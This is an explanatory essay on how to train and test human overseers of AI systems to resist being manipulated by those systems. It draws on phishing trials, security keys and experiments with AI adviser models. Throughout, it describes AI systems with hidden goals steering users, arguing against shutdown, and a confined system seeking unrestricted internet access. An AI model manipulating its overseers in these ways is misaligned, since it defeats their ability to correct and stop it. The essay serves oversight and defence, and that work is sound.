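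Much depends on which belief the system tries to change. An engineer's conviction that people should be able to switch off AI systems may be as hard to change as a vote for president. But the engineer has no settled view on whether this morning's odd test result justifies a shutdown, because the question is new and technical, and the system may know more about it than anyone else involved. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

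## What should a training programme for overseers contain, and how could it be tested?

No one seems to have published a trial of a complete course for people who oversee AI systems. A company that wants one has to assemble it from parts that researchers have tried on students, office staff and online volunteers. In the table, "supported" means researchers found a benefit in a related setting, "plausible" means the evidence is indirect or mixed, and "untested" means there is no clear trial result.

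| Part of the course | Main evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A demonstration that the trainee can be fooled | Students who saw their own mistake resisted fake authorities best | Plausible |
| Practice against a live AI persuader | One inconclusive experiment with 61 people | Untested |
| Delaying the decision | A small trial of mindfulness training against phishing | Plausible |
| Checking by a second route | Strong when technology does the checking, weak for a general instruction to verify | Plausible |
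| Reporting | Staff reports exposed real phishing campaigns | Supported |
| Short boosters | Reminders helped in some fraud and misinformation experiments | Supported in tests, not at work |
| Honest cases mixed with manipulative ones | Practice with feedback improved discernment little or not at all | Essential for testing, plausible as training |

The demonstration should come before anyone tells trainees what to look for. Each trainee could read an AI system's account of a fault, decide in writing whether to let the system run, and then see the log entries the account left out. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of people using AI agents, recommends this kind of experience, calling it a "security flight simulator". In two of its groups, over 90 per cent of those who noticed a simulated attack said they would be more cautious in future. But people who notice an attack may be more careful to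 begin with, and those who say they will be more cautious may not be. The people who missed the attack need the lesson most, so a demonstration has to show them what they missed.

In live practice, the trainee would argue for a shutdown while a model argued against it. The company controls that model, so it can reveal the model's plan afterwards. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that could be adapted for this. Before each reply, the chatbot chose whether to use one of 17 manipulative tactics, and the interface used that plan to label the reply for the user. Labelling replies from the text alone was much harder. Two of the researchers agreed only moderately on 100 replies (a kappa of 0.35 to 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them.

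If people who study manipulation disagree about which replies contain it, a course shouldn't depend on trainees naming the tactic. A few fixed habits would ask less of them:

- **Delay.** The overseer never dismisses an alarm during the conversation in which the system explains it. The system should be paused or restricted in the meantime, because otherwise the delay gives it more time to run.
- **Check by a second route.** The overseer consults records that the system can't edit, or a colleague who hasn't discussed the matter with it.
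- **Report.** The overseer tells a named person about any attempt to influence the decision, including one that succeeded.

People are unlikely to start checking just because they are suspicious. Smith and colleagues told users through the interface that the chatbot was manipulating them, yet only 1.1 per cent of the users' 1,927 messages asked for sources or proof. Overseers also need to practise reporting after a mistake. In Lain and colleagues' 15-month phishing trial, only 6 per cent of staff who fell for a message and saw no training page reported it straight away. Staff who received confirmation that a report was correct later reported more, though some may simply have been better at spotting phishing.

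### Defences that work on people who have been fooled

A hardware security key, a small device that an employee uses along with a password to log in, protects an account even when the employee believes a fake message. The key responds only to the website where the employee registered it, so a fake site may collect the password but can't get a response that the real site would accept.

The reported results for security keys and other login protections are far better than those of any phishing course. KrebsOnSecurity (2018), a security news site, reported that none of Google's more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since early 2017, when the company made security keys compulsory. In a year-long study with two American universities, Google (2019) found that adding a recovery phone number to an account could block 99 per cent of bulk phishing attacks and 66 per cent of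 targeted ones. PortSwigger's *Password protection survey shows every little helps* reports that prompts on the user's own device blocked about 90 per cent of targeted attacks. Gizmodo reported that security keys stopped every attempted takeover in the study.

Google's figure for its employees is far better than any result in the training trials, but Google makes security keys, reported the figure itself and had no comparison group. The figure also covers only stolen accounts, since a key can't stop someone from emailing a confidential file to a stranger.

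Call-back rules apply the same idea to payments, although unlike a key, they work only if people follow them. Whenever a supplier emails to say its bank details have changed, the accounts clerk phones the supplier on the number already on file, even if the email looks genuine.

Similar measures can protect some of an overseer's work. A company can require two people to approve wider access, or have a system pause automatically when its logging stops, so that nobody has to argue for pausing it. These measures cover actions and events that the company can specify beforehand.

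The overseer's judgement itself has no such protection. A security key compares a website with the one on record, and a call-back reaches someone who knows the supplier's real account number. When an overseer must decide whether an odd test result makes a system too dangerous to run, there is no correct answer on file, and there may be nobody to call who knows it. An automatic pause only postpones this judgement, because someone must eventually decide whether to restart the system, and the system may argue persuasively that the pause was unnecessary.

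### An AI adviser during the conversation

A company could also give overseers help while they talk with the system. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, tested a second AI model, called a warden, that reads the conversation and advises the user privately. After each message from the first model, the warden either warns the user or stays silent. It can't block anything, and the user makes the final decision.

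The 120 participants each completed four tasks with an AI system: choosing between job candidates, granting a coding assistant access to files, picking a business strategy and investing in a fund. In two of the four, chosen at random, the system had a hidden goal, such as steering the user to a fund with high broker fees. In the other two it was honest. Each participant had an AI adviser for all four tasks or for none. The system was Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and the adviser was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash.

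The persuader succeeded 65.4 per cent of the time without the adviser and 30.4 per cent with it. The reduction was 45 percentage points in the investment task, 39 in the file task and 38 in the strategy task. In the hiring task it was 19 points and not statistically significant.

The adviser also made people less likely to make the right decision when the system was honest, by an average of 8.6 points. If the two conditions had about equal numbers of people, the true average drop could be anywhere from zero to about 20 points. In the hiring task, the adviser often flagged a normal discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. Wrong decisions in the file task did less harm, because users who refused access to a folder usually offered the particular files instead.

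Whether the adviser does more good than harm depends on how common manipulation is. On these figures, it prevents 35 bad decisions in every 100 manipulative conversations and spoils about 9 good ones in every 100 honest conversations. If honest conversations outnumber manipulative ones by more than about four to one, it spoils more decisions than it saves, though the ones it saves may matter more.

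The experiment doesn't show why the adviser worked. People without one received no warning, so simply having an adviser may have put the others on guard. The persuader's published instructions don't mention an adviser, and a persuader told about one might write messages to mislead both the user and the adviser. An overseer could also take the adviser's silence as a sign that nothing is wrong.

Wachowiak and colleagues also ran thousands of simulations in which a language model replaced the user. Some were closer to oversight work, such as one in which a confined AI system asked its safety operator for unrestricted internet access. Across 14 situations, the adviser reduced the persuader's success rate from 34.7 to 12.3 per cent. Even an adviser no more capable than the simulated user reduced it to 13.5 per cent. That result is encouraging for people who hope to supervise strong systems with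 weaker ones, but the simulated users generally followed the advice more closely than people did.

#### Compared with training beforehand

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) compared a briefing before a conversation with alerts during it. In the experiment, 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that used flattery, biased descriptions and other manipulative methods at fixed points. Some people first read a briefing on these methods. Others saw a cartoon dog that barked and displayed a prompt when a separate model detected one of them. Each group had 30 people.

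| Group | Followed the chatbot's steer |
|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% |
| Briefing, and writing an example of manipulation | 59.3% |
| Alerts that users could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Alerts that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable alerts did significantly better than no help, but this doesn't show that they beat the briefing. By a rough calculation, they could be anywhere from 17 points better than it to 4 points worse. Nearly a third of the alerts in that group appeared on replies where the researchers had planned no manipulation. The compliance figures cover only manipulative suggestions, so it is unclear whether the alerts also made people less likely to follow good ones.

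Participants could flag any message they thought was manipulative, but 80 per cent never flagged any of the planned attempts. The dismissable alerts changed what people chose without making them noticeably better at identifying manipulation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues point out that such a monitor is a second layer of persuasion, and that someone with other motives could use it to steer people. They want independent auditors to examine the monitor as well as the chatbot.

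Smith and colleagues found a larger effect with their labels. Among 488 people who asked a manipulative chatbot for advice, beliefs moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards its hidden goal without the labels and 3.3 points with them. But the labels came from the chatbot's own plan, which a company wouldn't have for a system hiding its intentions. Nobody in the experiment talked with an honest chatbot, so part of the benefit could come from the labels making people more suspicious in general. Smith and colleagues also worry that such an interface could become a "protective honeypot", which warns people about manipulation while implying that they can safely keep talking.

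The tasks and persuaders were too different to rank these results against Orchinik and Rand's finding that a warning before a political conversation roughly halved the model's influence. None of the experiments combined a course with help during the conversation. A trial could compare people given training, an adviser, both or neither. It could also vary how often the adviser speaks. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) describes an experiment on this last question that uses a simulated call from a fake prosecutor. The design assumes that a victim's suspicion rises and falls during a scam.

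### How to test the course

A convincing test would resemble the attack that worries the company, while keeping the comparison fair:

1. Randomly assign half of the overseers to take the course now and half to take it after the trial.
2. Give the persuader the course materials and instruct it to get around them.
3. Stage attempts without notice during ordinary work, among honest messages that include urgent and alarming ones.
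4. Repeat the exercises after three and six months with new scenarios.
5. Record whether each person complied, checked or reported, and do the same for the honest messages.

The trained and untrained groups must face the same exercises, because taking part reminds people to be careful. Some attempts should use a persuader that has information about the course, and others should use one that doesn't. If trained overseers resist the uninformed persuader much better, their protection depends on the persuader lacking that information. Colleagues who share an office will talk about the course, which would make the two groups more alike and hide part of the course's benefit.

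Researchers testing the training should check what participants remember and how the persuader behaved. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment on disclosing a chatbot's intention to persuade. Of the people who saw the disclosure, 79.1 per cent could recall it, but 29.5 per cent of the control group reported seeing a label that had never appeared, so people's recollections are a poor record of who received a warning. The experimenters also searched the transcripts for differences in the chatbot's behaviour between the groups. Tests with an informed persuader need the same check, because the persuader might treat trained and untrained people differently.

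#### How many people it would take

Suppose that 10 per cent of untrained overseers comply with a manipulative request, and that the course halves this to 5 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

- n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the compliance rates without and with training, 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to the 80 per cent chance of detection. With rates of 0.10 and 0.05, this gives 7.84 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 people per group. The two groups together would need about 860 people who can stop a system, which is more than any AI company is likely to have.

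A halving is much easier to detect when the attack usually succeeds.

| Compliance without training | Compliance with training | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | About 430 |
| 20% | 10% | About 200 |
| 40% | 20% | About 80 |
| 60% | 30% | About 40 |

A small trial therefore needs a persuader strong enough to fool most untrained people. It also needs fewer people if it measures how far beliefs move instead of counting yes-or-no decisions. Smith and colleagues calculated that they needed 130 people per group to detect an effect of 0.35 standard deviations. But a change in belief is weaker evidence than a change in an overseer's behaviour.

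Testing the same people repeatedly helps less than it seems to. With 15 overseers in each group, 29 attempts on each person would give 435 results per group, but one person's results tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between them is r, then k people facing m attempts each provide as much information as the following number of independent results:

- Effective number = k × m ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × r]

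With a correlation of 0.1, the 435 results give only about as much information as 114 independent ones. Even unlimited attempts could not raise this effective number above k ÷ r, or 150. The overseers would also soon notice the constant testing.

Several companies could pool their overseers for a trial, or a company could test the course first on a larger group of engineers who do similar work, then run a smaller trial on its own overseers to look for very large effects and obvious problems. A result from a thousand engineers would leave some doubt about whether the course works for overseers, but probably less than a result from thirty overseers that could be due to chance.

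A company may also want to know how often its trained staff fail, regardless of how much the course helped. If they complete 30 exercises without a failure, their true failure rate could still be nearly one in ten. With a true failure rate of p, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)³⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 9.5 per cent. The rule of three gives a quick estimate of this upper limit (at 95 per cent confidence), which is about 3 ÷ n after n exercises without a failure. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent would therefore take about 300 exercises without a failure, or nearly six years at one a week. The limit applies only to attacks like those in the exercises.

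### Deceiving staff

Unannounced exercises involve lying to employees. The company in Lain and colleagues' 15-month trial had told staff that it might send fake phishing messages, but it didn't ask for their consent to the study or explain it to them afterwards. The researchers considered the risk minimal because employees receive real phishing anyway, but they acknowledged that such experiments can waste people's time and make them distrust their employer. The company cancelled one planned message, a simulated fraud in the chief executive's name, because it confused staff.

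A badly chosen lure in a phishing test can harm morale. In December 2020 the web-hosting company GoDaddy emailed staff about a $650 holiday bonus that turned out to be a test, and it apologised after complaints. Such incidents do not show how often exercises harm morale or how long the harm lasts, so a trial for overseers should measure trust in the employer before and after the exercises, including whether people still feel able to report their mistakes.

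The argument that staff face the same risk every day is weaker for overseers, because few people have an AI system trying to change their loyalties for months in their normal work. Realistic tests can also require personal information. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which university engineers train a language model on staff emails to write more convincing test messages. A company would be similarly tempted, since it may hold records of everything its overseers have told the system.

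Overseers could agree in advance to a programme of exercises without knowing the dates. Under the agreement, testers could be barred from making threats or using information about health or family, and required to explain each exercise afterwards. Individual results could be kept out of decisions about pay and promotion. Someone outside the overseers' management should be able to stop an exercise. These limits would make the exercises milder than a real attack, so good results would be only weak evidence that overseers could resist blackmail or an emotional attachment built over a year.

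The exercises also create a security risk. A model that has practised defeating the training, and the transcripts of its successes, would help anyone who wanted to manipulate the same people. The company should keep both away from the system under oversight. Overseers also need to report a suspected drill as they would a real attempt, so that they don't dismiss a real attempt as a drill.

### What a certificate should say

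A certificate can make people overestimate their protection. In Smith and colleagues' experiment, people became about 11 points more confident in their beliefs after talking with the manipulative chatbot, whether or not they saw the labels. A trained overseer may also leave a conversation more confident than the evidence justifies, and a certificate gives them another reason to trust that feeling. The course should ask trainees to predict how often they will be fooled and then show them how often they were.

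Managers may read too much into a certificate that says only that someone passed, and drop the second approver or let the system share more of an overseer's work. A safer certificate would give the number of exercises, the kinds of attack they covered, the highest failure rate consistent with the results, and an expiry date. For someone who passed all 30 exercises, it would give a failure rate of "up to 10 per cent".
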